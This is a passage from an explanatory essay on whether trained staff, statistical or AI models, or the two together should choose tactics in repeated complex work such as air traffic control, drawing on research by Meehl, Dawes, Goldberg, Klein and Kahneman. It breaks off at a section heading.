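# Choosing Tactics in Complex, Repeated Situations: Trained Staff, Automated Models, or Both

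## The decision, the people and the models compared

Some jobs consist largely of repeatedly deciding how to handle the same kinds of complex situation. Air traffic controllers, military planners, factory inspectors, retail merchandisers and sports coaches all do this kind of work. Computer programs can now make many of these choices, or propose one for a person to accept or reject. People disagree about who should make the final decision. Some would leave it to the program, some put more trust in trained judgement, and some want staff to decide after seeing the program's advice.

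Suppose two aircraft are on converging paths and the lower one needs to climb, but the other is in its way. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that British trainees learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart in height. The controller can climb the lower aircraft and stop it 1,000 feet below the other, turn the other aircraft to pass behind so that the first is free to climb, or wait and watch. Each of these is a tactic, meaning one of several available ways of handling the situation within a goal that someone else has set. Here the regulator set the minimum distances, and neighbouring controllers have agreed the height at which each aircraft will leave the sector (the block of airspace that one controller looks after). Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep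 aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, so waiting fits poorly with their training.

Controllers can do more than tell an aircraft to turn, climb or wait. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven kinds of instruction in common use at the London control centre, including flying direct to a waypoint, changing speed, and descending so as to be level by a given point. Most of them can be given to either aircraft at almost any moment, and any of them may put an aircraft in the path of a third. Nobody on the ground knows exactly how heavy an aircraft is, how its airline prefers to fly a descent, how quickly the pilot will respond, or what the wind is doing at that height. A setting like this is complex because there are many options, their effects interact, and no one can be certain what any option will do.

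A complex situation may also have several good answers. In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) gave nine Swedish trainees and five experienced controllers the same crossing conflict four times each, mirroring it and mixing it with other scenarios so that nobody would recognise it. The two aircraft flew level, at equal speed and at right angles, and would lose separation after 104 seconds. Turning either one about 30 degrees left or right was enough to prevent that. Seven participants usually turned one aircraft to pass behind the other, four usually turned it to pass in front, and three did each half the time. Participants gave their first instruction between 23 and 80 seconds in. One thought passing behind "feels safer", while another wanted to share the delay between the two flights.

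### What repetition does

A setting is repeated when situations of the same type return often enough for a person or a program to learn what usually works, even if no two are identical. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a program that sorts conflicts between aircraft into at most 36 types, using four kinds of relative vertical movement, three of relative heading and three of relative speed. For each type, the program has a list of manoeuvres, already ranked. If one aircraft is catching up another, the list starts with speed control or a temporary sideways offset; if they are head-on, it starts with a change of height or a lane change. An inspector may see hundreds of near-identical parts in a shift, but a military planner may wait years for a second operation like the first, and then learn little about how the rejected plans would have gone.

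Repetition gives staff practice and gives programs data to learn from. Trainees at NATS, the British air traffic service, spend five months on a basic course with about 30 simulator exercises, and an instructor guides them and grades each one. Pepper and colleagues have records of more than 20 million flights from 2016 onwards, and their simulator runs simple scenarios at up to 200 times real speed. A program that learns by trial and error can therefore get through thousands of hours of traffic, far more than any trainee could. Repetition also bores people, and their attention slips on a long, quiet watch, a problem that programs don't have.

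### Four arrangements

"Staff" here means people who are trained to make the decision and do so as their job. A model is any fixed procedure, simple or complex, that turns recorded facts into a choice or a score. Staff and models can divide the work in four ways.

Staff can choose tactics alone, even with good tools to inform them. Air traffic controllers worked this way when Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Their tools predicted flight paths and flagged possible conflicts but did not suggest what to do.

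A model can also choose tactics alone. No one allows this in live air traffic control, but it is routine in simulators. Carvell and colleagues put programs in charge of a simulated sector for thirty minutes at a time while instructors watched and graded them.

Staff can also choose after seeing a recommendation, which is a tactic the model proposes. If they choose a different tactic, that is an override. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses software called SMART in this way. It draws on about 200 streams of data on weather, congestion and other conditions, and suggests routes and schedules to traffic managers, who oversee the overall flow of traffic. Controllers still keep individual aircraft apart. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, whose company builds the software, said of the managers, "They make the decision, they are the decider."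 According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, FAA staff should review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. A rule like this puts a human in the loop, meaning that no tactic goes ahead until a person has approved or chosen it. SMART began around Washington in September 2026. Broderick (2026), in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, reported that the agency had taken an AI-powered air traffic system nationwide by 11 November.

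In the remaining arrangement, the model acts and staff supervise, stepping in when they see something wrong. This can look much like the FAA's arrangement, in which the model only recommends, with the same person at the same screen. But a supervised model's tactic goes ahead if the person does nothing, whereas a recommended tactic does not, so a lapse of attention does far more harm under supervision.

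The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2026), draws similar lines. Its four levels of AI range from tools that only gather and analyse information, through assistance to a human decision-maker and automatic decisions under human oversight, to operations with little or no human intervention at the time. These levels match the four arrangements only roughly, because at the lowest level staff still choose alone, but with better information. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants that person to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery.

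### Kinds of model

The simplest model is a weighted sum. Someone lists the facts that matter about each possible tactic, such as the extra miles flown, the minutes of delay and the closest distance between the aircraft, and gives each a fixed weight. The model adds up the weighted values and selects the tactic with the best total, and anyone can check the result by hand.

Hand-written rules take the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". The ranked lists for 36 types of conflict are one example. Another is Hawk, a program that Carvell and colleagues tested. Its developers wrote its decision tree after interviewing controllers at length and studying the training material. Because such rules rely on what experts can put into words, they may miss other things the experts know.

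An optimiser starts from a goal and searches for the plan that best meets it. Falcon, the other program in the same tests, represents each aircraft's journey as a sequence of waypoints and heights. It repeatedly alters the sequence to find a safe path that reaches the required exit and wastes little distance. Its developers had to define "safe" and "wasteful" in numbers, and the quality of its plans depends on those definitions.

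A learned model gets its weights from examples or from trial and error rather than from an expert. Pepper and colleagues mention some that train in the simulator and are rewarded for good control. Learned models can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write a rule for, but they can also pick up quirks of the training data. For example, a program trained on perfectly predictable aircraft may do badly with real ones.

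A language model is a learned model that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in words. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine such models as the controller in radio exchanges, using five styles of instruction. The best score for overlap with a real controller's wording was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. Showing the models a worked transcript brought eight of the nine closer to the controller's wording but did not improve the marks for their decisions. The models often sounded like controllers but chose incorrectly. The experiment varied the instructions, so it gives little evidence of how a language model would perform after training on controllers' actual decisions.

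### Two ways of scoring a choice

There are two main ways to score the choices of staff and models to see which were better. Expert judges can grade each decision, or someone can count what happened afterwards.

Carvell and colleagues had instructors from the training college watch three runs by each program and grade each skill on a four-point scale. A separate assessor weighed their reports. Neither program let two aircraft come too close in the first round of tests, so a count of results would have missed the safety problems. The assessors marked both programs as unsatisfactory on safety, and noted six occasions when Hawk had kept aircraft far enough apart without making sure that it would. A slower climb or a late reply from a pilot could have turned any of these into an incident.

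Judges only partly agree with one another, however. In a separate check, at least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some by programs and some by human trainees. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Judges may also favour tactics they recognise. Hawk did better than Falcon on control technique partly because its rules came from controllers, so its solutions looked like the ones the college teaches. A sound but unfamiliar tactic could lose marks for the same reason. In the extreme case where "correct" means "what the experts would do", no model can score higher than the experts.

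Experts also don't always agree with themselves. In a European project that Westin and colleagues describe, controllers received advice from a decision aid without knowing that half of it replayed their own earlier solutions. They rejected 61 of 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*. Controllers may vary from day to day, which would be a problem for anyone using their judgments as a measure. Or they may resist advice from any source, including a colleague, which would matter less for a judge who grades runs without knowing who or what produced them.

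Outcome scoring avoids these problems by counting results such as losses of separation, fuel burned, extra distance and minutes of delay. But luck affects every result, and the events that matter most are rare. Neither Hawk nor Falcon had a loss of separation in their first three half-hour runs, so that measure alone could not have distinguished them. Outcome scores also cover only what someone chose to measure. Pepper and colleagues include an indicator of assured safety among their measures, but still say that the numbers do not capture whether a decision was appropriate. Outside a simulator, nobody sees what would have happened under the tactic that staff rejected.

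### What a fair comparison needs

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complain that researchers often declare a program better than people with little evidence of how well people perform. One such result relied on a single human participant. Among other things, they recommend giving people and programs the same cases, or at least cases of matching type and difficulty, so that neither side scores better just because its cases were easier.

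Both sides should also have the same information. Staff often have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model does not receive, such as hesitation in a pilot's voice. A study can withhold this information to test judgement on the recorded facts, or leave it in to test the job as people do it. Either test is legitimate, but the study should say which it ran. Workload can differ as well. The trainees on the NATS course talk to their pilots by voice, whereas the programs sent instructions through a software link and were not marked on communication.

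The comparison also has to account for time, because a controller with 104 seconds to act and an optimiser with an hour to search are doing different tasks. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to remove needless fatigue when it is irrelevant to the question, but to keep it when the question is who copes better with a tiring task. If the job is repetitive, a short test on fresh volunteers probably overestimates how well staff would perform.

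Finally, anyone comparing a model with staff has to specify whether they mean the best controller in a centre, the average one or the majority vote of a panel, because a model may beat the average controller and lose to the best. An employer deciding how to run every shift mostly cares about the average, since the best person cannot work all of them. The best controller is the relevant comparison for someone asking whether human skill can still outdo the model.

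### A thousand invented cases

An example with invented numbers will make the later arguments easier to follow. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each with two options, one of which turns out to be right. Ordinary trained staff and a model each choose with the same information and the same amount of time, and neither sees the other's answer. All mistakes are equally serious.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
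|---|---|---|---|
| Staff right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Staff wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The model is right in 50 more cases than the staff, but they often make different mistakes. Because there are only two options, staff and model must have picked the same one whenever both were right or both were wrong, so they agree in 750 cases and differ in 250. If somebody could always tell which to believe in those 250, the pair would be right in 950 cases. In the remaining 50, both are wrong. Real tactical choices are rarely this simple, because there are usually more than two options, several may work, and a loss of separation is far worse than a few wasted miles.

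Real comparisons produce the same kind of table. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned for the task with the majority view of experts on 89 items. Both were right on 24, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The models scored 63% and the experts 42%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78%, but that is a ceiling calculated afterwards, and no working system achieved it.

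*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) proves when a pair can beat both of its members, which is called synergy. If the final decision follows staff and model wherever they agree, synergy requires most disagreements to be settled in favor of whichever side is right. In the invented example, the disagreements are the 250 cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts test questions into the same four cells. On most of the question sets, questions that only the AI got right far outnumbered those that only the human got right. There were few cases in which a person could have corrected the AI, and the gain depended on finding them.

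## The case for letting the model choose

In the invented example, someone who always followed the model would be right in 850 of the 1,000 cases. Staff who saw both answers would do better only if they settled more than 150 of the 250 disagreements correctly. One school of psychologists thinks people seldom manage this, and that where a decent formula exists, people should follow it.

The school began with Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist whose book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* came out in 1954. Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a trained person forms a judgement from the facts, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the same facts. He found about 20 studies that tested the two, and in all of them the formula won or roughly tied, although many psychologists had expected any experienced clinician to beat it. Dawes (1979) recounts in *The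 Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that by 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the clinicians had won, and that a colleague soon disputed it.

By 1996 there were 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, and Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula was almost always at least as accurate. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues reported in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did in 6% to 16%. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, repeats a slightly lower figure for clinicians of at most 5%.

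In about half the studies, neither side had much of an advantage. Supporters of formulas treat a tie as a reason to use the formula, because it costs almost nothing to run. This argument is reasonable for sorting graduate school applications, but weaker for a control room that needs somebody at the screen anyway. The studies also concern health and human behaviour, so the result does not automatically apply to aircraft or stock levels.

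Newer work on criminal courts is less one-sided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparisons with human judges gave mixed results. Experiments give both sides the same short file, which leaves out much of what a judge sees in court. Field studies keep those details, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The review was not an exhaustive search and covers only one field, but it is a reason to doubt that "almost always" still holds wherever people and formulas are compared.

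### A formula that beats the person it copies

The school's oddest finding is that a model built only from a person's own judgements can be more accurate than that person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings of 861 psychiatric patients by 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, and rated each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' real diagnoses to set the weights.

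The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the real diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model. The correlation was 0.39 for the best psychologist and 0.43 for the best model. The models still did better than the psychologists when Goldberg built them on a small set of patients and tested them on others.

Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Because of boredom, fatigue, illness or distraction, the same person may judge the same profile differently on two occasions. These differences have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only lower accuracy. The model weighs the scores as the clinician usually does, without this inconsistency.

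The lens model equation makes this exact. Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues published the original in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker rewrote it in the form that Goldberg used. It treats a judge as someone who cannot see the outcome directly and has to look at it through a set of cues, as if through a lens:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- **r** is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judge's predictions and what really happened.
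- **Re** is how predictable the world is from these cues. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. The "e" is for environment.
- **Rs** is how closely a weighted sum of the cues can reproduce the judge's own predictions. The "s" is for subject, the person being studied.
- **G** is the correlation between the results of those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues about the right weights.
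- **C** is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave over, in the outcomes on one side and in the judge's predictions on the other. It is above zero if the judge sees something real that a weighted sum of the cues misses, such as a telling combination of two cues.

Suppose a judge has good weights (G = 0.9), makes predictions that mostly follow them (Rs = 0.8), and has no extra insight (C = 0). In a fairly predictable setting (Re = 0.7), the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. If the judge applied the same weights with perfect consistency (Rs = 1), accuracy would rise to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, without the judge learning anything new. Correcting the weights as well would raise it to 0.70, the most that any weighted sum of these cues can achieve.

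When Rs is 1, the last square root is zero, so a model of the judge loses whatever insight C measures. Replacing the judge with the model is worthwhile only if that insight is small. In this example, the judge would need a C of about 0.29 to match the model. Goldberg's typical psychologist had a C of 0.08 over all the patients, and between −0.16 and 0.19 in the seven hospitals and clinics the patients came from. These psychologists believed that the skill lay in reading the pattern of the whole profile, which is the kind of skill C would measure.

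But the gain was small, and in two of the seven groups the typical psychologist did better than the typical model. Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random inconsistencies in the ratings, so the model had little left to remove. An employer could therefore get much the same benefit from a panel, if it could afford to have 29 people judge every case. A low Rs does not always mean carelessness, because a judge who follows a sound but complicated rule also departs from a weighted sum.

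Dawes knew of one published case in which models of experts' judgments did not beat the experts. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then noticed that a few extreme values distorted many of the financial ratios the officers had used. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

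The case for the model can hold even when experts are good at their jobs. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers and found that people were on average fairly accurate. The claim is that they would be more accurate if they applied what they know consistently. The Swedish controllers who faced one conflict four times might well have benefited from this consistency, and perhaps those who rejected replays of their own solutions would have too.

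### Picking the cues and adding them up

If the model of a judge works because it distils the judge's expertise, the judge's weights should beat weights chosen without that expertise. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by drawing 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a better test score could never count against a student, and put all cues on a common scale. They also tried weighting every cue equally.

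The table gives the average correlations Dawes reports with actual outcomes. The last column uses weights fitted to past outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
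| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights beat both everywhere. This counts against the idea that the model distils expertise. The judges contributed the list of cues and the knowledge of whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. After that, almost any consistent way of adding up the cues would be good enough.

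It works because weights matter less than one might think. If two cues are unrelated, a score that gives the first cue double weight has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that gives the second cue double weight. Cues usually overlap, which raises the correlation further. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that small changes to the best weights change the result very little.

The fitted weights did much better than equal weights in the first row and worse in the others. The first row had 861 patients for 11 cues, or 78 per cue, while the two rows on grades had 90 students for 10 cues, or 9 per cue. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. Which kind of model is worth building therefore depends on how many past cases there are. An air traffic service with records of millions of flights can fit its weights, but a military planner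 with a handful of past operations would do better to list the factors that matter, put them on a common scale and add them up.

The judges were poor at combining information. Dawes describes a 1972 study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded a number of features and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. Dawes makes a similar point about chess, where grandmasters consider no more moves than ordinary experts do, but know which ones to consider.

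Combining cues is hard because they come in different units. To compare a student who has an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7, you need to know how widely each number varies and how well it predicts success, and few people do. A controller who weighs four extra miles for one aircraft against two minutes' delay for another has the same problem. Dawes and Corrigan say the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

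Courts already use something close to this. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk tools in use are traditional statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known in the United States, adds up nine factors with weights that its designers seem to have rounded to whole numbers. Evidence that machine learning predicts crime any better is mixed, probably because these tools have only a few simple inputs, such as age and past convictions. Machine learning helps most with images, sound and text, so a simple sum may not match it on richer data.

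A weighted sum works well when more of each cue is always better, or always worse, whatever the other cues are. This is true of miles flown and minutes of delay, but not of the angle of a turn. In the Swedish experiment, some controllers turned an aircraft left and others turned it right, and a model that averaged their turns would have sent it straight ahead into the conflict. A model for choosing tactics therefore has to score each tactic separately and take the best, rather than average what people did.

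The philosophers Bishop and Trout think that experts facing high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve". They concede that finding the formula takes some expertise.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the standard objection to relying on a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, with 90% confidence, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always does. If you know that he broke his leg this morning, you would obviously be right to ignore the formula. Nobody collecting data on cinema visits would have thought to record broken legs, and they are too rare for a formula to learn from anyway. The broken leg stands for any rare, decisive fact that staff know and the model lacks. For a controller, it might be a pilot's report of smoke in the cabin.

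Meehl accepted that such cases exist but replied that people see too many of them. When people can see the formula's answer and are free to depart from it, most of the special circumstances they find turn out to be ordinary.

In the thousand cases, false alarms can quickly outweigh the gain from catching real broken legs. Suppose that 20 of the model's 150 errors are true broken legs. If staff overrule the model only in those 20 cases, the score rises from 850 to 870. But suppose they also think they see a broken leg in 80 ordinary cases. The model is right in about 87% of ordinary cases, so overruling it in those 80 spoils about 69 correct answers and repairs about 11 wrong ones. The score falls to about 811, below the model's own 850, even though the staff caught every real broken leg. About 27 false alarms are enough to cancel the gain.

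Dawes gives some reasons why people would raise so many exceptions. They remember vivid ones, such as the person with a modest IQ score who earned a doctorate, and forget the many cases that went as the formula predicted. One hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors", although no clinician had ever beaten it. Exceptions can also do harm that is easy to miss when places are limited. If a committee admits a student with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score, who may have had an equal talent that nobody looked for.

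Meehl's reply is weakest when the decisive fact is unmistakable. Smoke in the cabin, unlike "special talent", isn't a matter of opinion, and a controller who overruled a model only for facts of that sort would seldom raise a false alarm. An employer could write down in advance which facts justify an override, and add any that turn up often to the model as new cues. The count above also treats all errors as equal. If missing a broken leg could kill people and a needless override only adds a few miles, many more than 27 false alarms may be acceptable. The arithmetic only gives staff a standard to meet, and how they use the freedom to override in real jobs still needs to be measured.

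### From forecast to tactic

Nearly all of this evidence is about forecasting, with judges and formulas predicting a diagnosis, a grade or a bankruptcy. An admissions formula ranks different people for the same treatment, but a controller must rank different tactics for one pair of aircraft. The tactic changes the outcome, so a model needs to predict what would happen under each one.

Dawes does include one real choice of action. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that was better at stopping a person from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and got three aims: stopping the person, avoiding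 serious injury and not endangering bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each available bullet on these aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the aims equally. The bullet with the highest total was rated both more effective and less harmful than the standard one. The city council accepted it, and the police adopted it.

Here a model chose the tactic, and people supplied the aims and the ratings. The model needed no past data because the experts could say how each bullet would behave. The weights again hardly mattered, because any sensible weights would have chosen one of the same eight bullets. Every other bullet was worse than some rival on one count and no better on the other. But the evidence that the choice was good consists of the ratings themselves and everyone's agreement. Dawes gives no figures on what happened when officers used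 the new bullet.

A model that learns from records has a harder time, because the records contain only the results of tactics that staff used, and staff don't choose tactics at random. Suppose controllers have resolved 1,000 conflicts, half easy and half hard. They mostly turned an aircraft in the hard ones and changed its height in the easy ones. The invented figures below show how often each tactic worked without a second instruction.

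| | Turn | Change of height |
|---|---|---|
| Easy conflicts | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Hard conflicts | 280 of 400 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All conflicts | 375 of 500 (75%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |

Turning works better in both easy and hard conflicts, but a model given only the bottom row would recommend changes of height. If the records mark which conflicts were hard, the model can compare conflicts of similar difficulty. It can't do this if the controllers judged difficulty from something nobody wrote down, such as hesitation in a pilot's voice. Records from more flights would not help, because they would have the same bias.

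Criminal courts have an extreme version of this problem, because their records can't show how defendants jailed before trial would have behaved if released. Even with a perfect forecast, someone has to decide how high a risk justifies jail, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard that as a question of values that data can't answer. Judges may also care about punishment or deterrence, which a forecast of reoffending leaves out. Similarly, a forecast of how close two aircraft will come does not determine how many extra miles a wider margin is worth.

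But staff learn from the same biased experience and misread it in their own ways. Dawes mentions a waiter who decides that certain customers are poor tippers, serves them badly, and takes the small tip as proof of good judgement. Similarly, a chosen student's success may reflect the teaching rather than the admissions officer's judgement. So the gap between forecasting and choosing weakens the case for the model but does little to strengthen the case for staff.

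Someone who can try both tactics on the same case can compare the results directly. A simulator like the one Pepper and colleagues built can run a conflict between aircraft with a turn, then rerun it with a change of height. The comparison is only as good as the simulated aircraft, but engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fly. A military planner has no nearly as reliable way to simulate how an enemy commander would have responded to a rejected plan.

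## The case for trained judgement

Psychologists in the field of naturalistic decision making think better of experts than Meehl's school does, largely because they have studied experts at work. Gary Klein, the field's best-known figure, began by studying fire commanders, who may have less than a minute to choose a tactic. He holds that experienced staff in such jobs can find a good tactic without comparing options, and that they often act on cues that no formula would be given.

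*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), published by Klein's company ShadowBox Training, reports that the first fire chief Klein interviewed said, "I don't make decisions", and explained that he just followed protocol. Klein's later research suggests that the chief was describing his experience accurately, in that he saw what kind of fire it was, knew what to do, and was not aware of choosing.

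### Deciding without comparing

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) reported on interviews with 26 officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak), most of them difficult or unusual. Each officer told the whole story before the interviewers asked any questions. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back over it, asking what the officer had seen and wanted at each moment and what else might have been possible. They counted a moment as a decision point if they could find at least two options, even if only a novice would have considered the second.

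The researchers found 156 decision points, and the officers thought they had settled 78% of them in under a minute. The researchers had expected the officers to describe hard choices, but the officers rarely did. In 127 cases (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works, without considering other options. Officers compared options in 18 cases (12%) and had to invent one in the other 11 (7%). Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had dealt with.

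Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In the model, the commander first recognises the type of situation. This gives the commander a sense of which goals matter, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. If the match is good, the commander takes the normal action. If something about the case looks different, the commander imagines carrying out the action to see where it might go wrong, then adopts it, adjusts it, or drops it and tries the next action that comes to mind.

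One rescue shows every step. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. He then imagined fastening it from behind, but that would strain her back, so he dropped the idea. A second standard device, a strap, had the same fault, and he could think of no adaptation simple enough to talk the crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind with one buckle, and he sent for it. All this took less than a minute, and he never weighed two of the options against each other.

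The belt was made for a firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists. He had not thought of it because crews no longer saw ropes as rescue tools. Anyone who takes the first workable option will sometimes miss a better one. Gary Klein answers that a fire grows while the commander thinks, and that the first option an experienced person thinks of is usually decent. *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, on Klein's website, calls the second point the model's most critical assertion.

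The fireground study cannot show whether that assertion is true. Klein and colleagues wanted to know how the officers decided and did not grade the decisions, some of which they thought were mistakes. The study relies on memories, some more than five years old, and someone who weighed two options for three seconds may not remember doing so. The researchers also had no formal check on whether two people would classify a decision the same way. On the other hand, they first pressed each officer for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for another explanation only if they found none, so their questions favoured the opposite of the result they got. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, told firefighters that the model describes what people actually do and can help explain bad decisions too.

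Later work by Klein's company has the same gap. ShadowBox Training's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories* (2026) reports interviews with 43 emergency department clinicians about challenging diagnoses. In 63.3% of the cases, the clinician had used a story to connect the symptoms to a possible illness, often within moments of seeing the patient. Only 30% of the cases involved listing the possible diagnoses and ruling them in or out. But the team set out to learn how clinicians reach successful diagnoses, so nobody can tell from these cases how often a convincing story leads to the wrong one. The clinicians did worry about this, and some refused to hear a colleague's reading of a heart trace before looking at it themselves.

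In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn against identifying experts by how they reason, and they include superior, repeatable performance in their definition of expertise. Klein's interviews show that experienced people decide by recognition, but by that standard, someone still has to establish where recognition can be trusted.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein worked on that question with an opponent, Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel prize-winning psychologist who had spent his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong in predictable ways. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that these forecasts were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty persisted. He named this the "illusion of validity". Around the same time,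 he read Meehl's book.

In 2009, after several years of joint work, Kahneman and Klein reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they agreed on most of what mattered. Both accepted that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation brings back what a person has learned and that memory supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same as someone who hears tiredness in a friend's voice on the phone.

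This kind of recognition needs two things. The first is a regular environment, in which the same signs are followed by the same results often enough to be learned. A building probably gives signs before it collapses, so a fire commander's sense that one is about to fall deserves some trust. A trader's hunch about a share price deserves very little, because the price would already reflect any useful public sign. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players sometimes lose good bets, but better play wins more often over time.

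The other requirement is enough practice, with quick and clear feedback. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours to learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, though most skills take far less. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

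Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. People tend to feel sure when the facts form a consistent picture, even if those facts are flimsy or all come from the same source. A skilled hunch and an unskilled one feel the same to the person having them. An employer deciding whether to trust a controller's or planner's instinct should therefore ask how regular the work is and how the person learned it, and pay little attention to how certain they sound.

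Skill in one task doesn't carry over to another, even within a single job. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It makes overconfidence more likely, because a person who has earned trust on one task may not notice when another is beyond their skill. They add that people who work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as engineers and weather forecasters, seem to know their limits better.

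Kahneman and Klein's two conditions also change what Meehl's evidence means. The review that collected the 136 studies behind the formula's good record left out weather and horse races. Most of the studies come from psychology and medicine, where outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Formulas often won there because they can detect weak signs and use them consistently. According to Kahneman and Klein, no study in that literature has shown clinicians missing a strong, simple sign that the formula used. They conclude that people do worse than formulas in irregular environments, which is a narrower claim than that people judge badly in general.

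### Which jobs qualify

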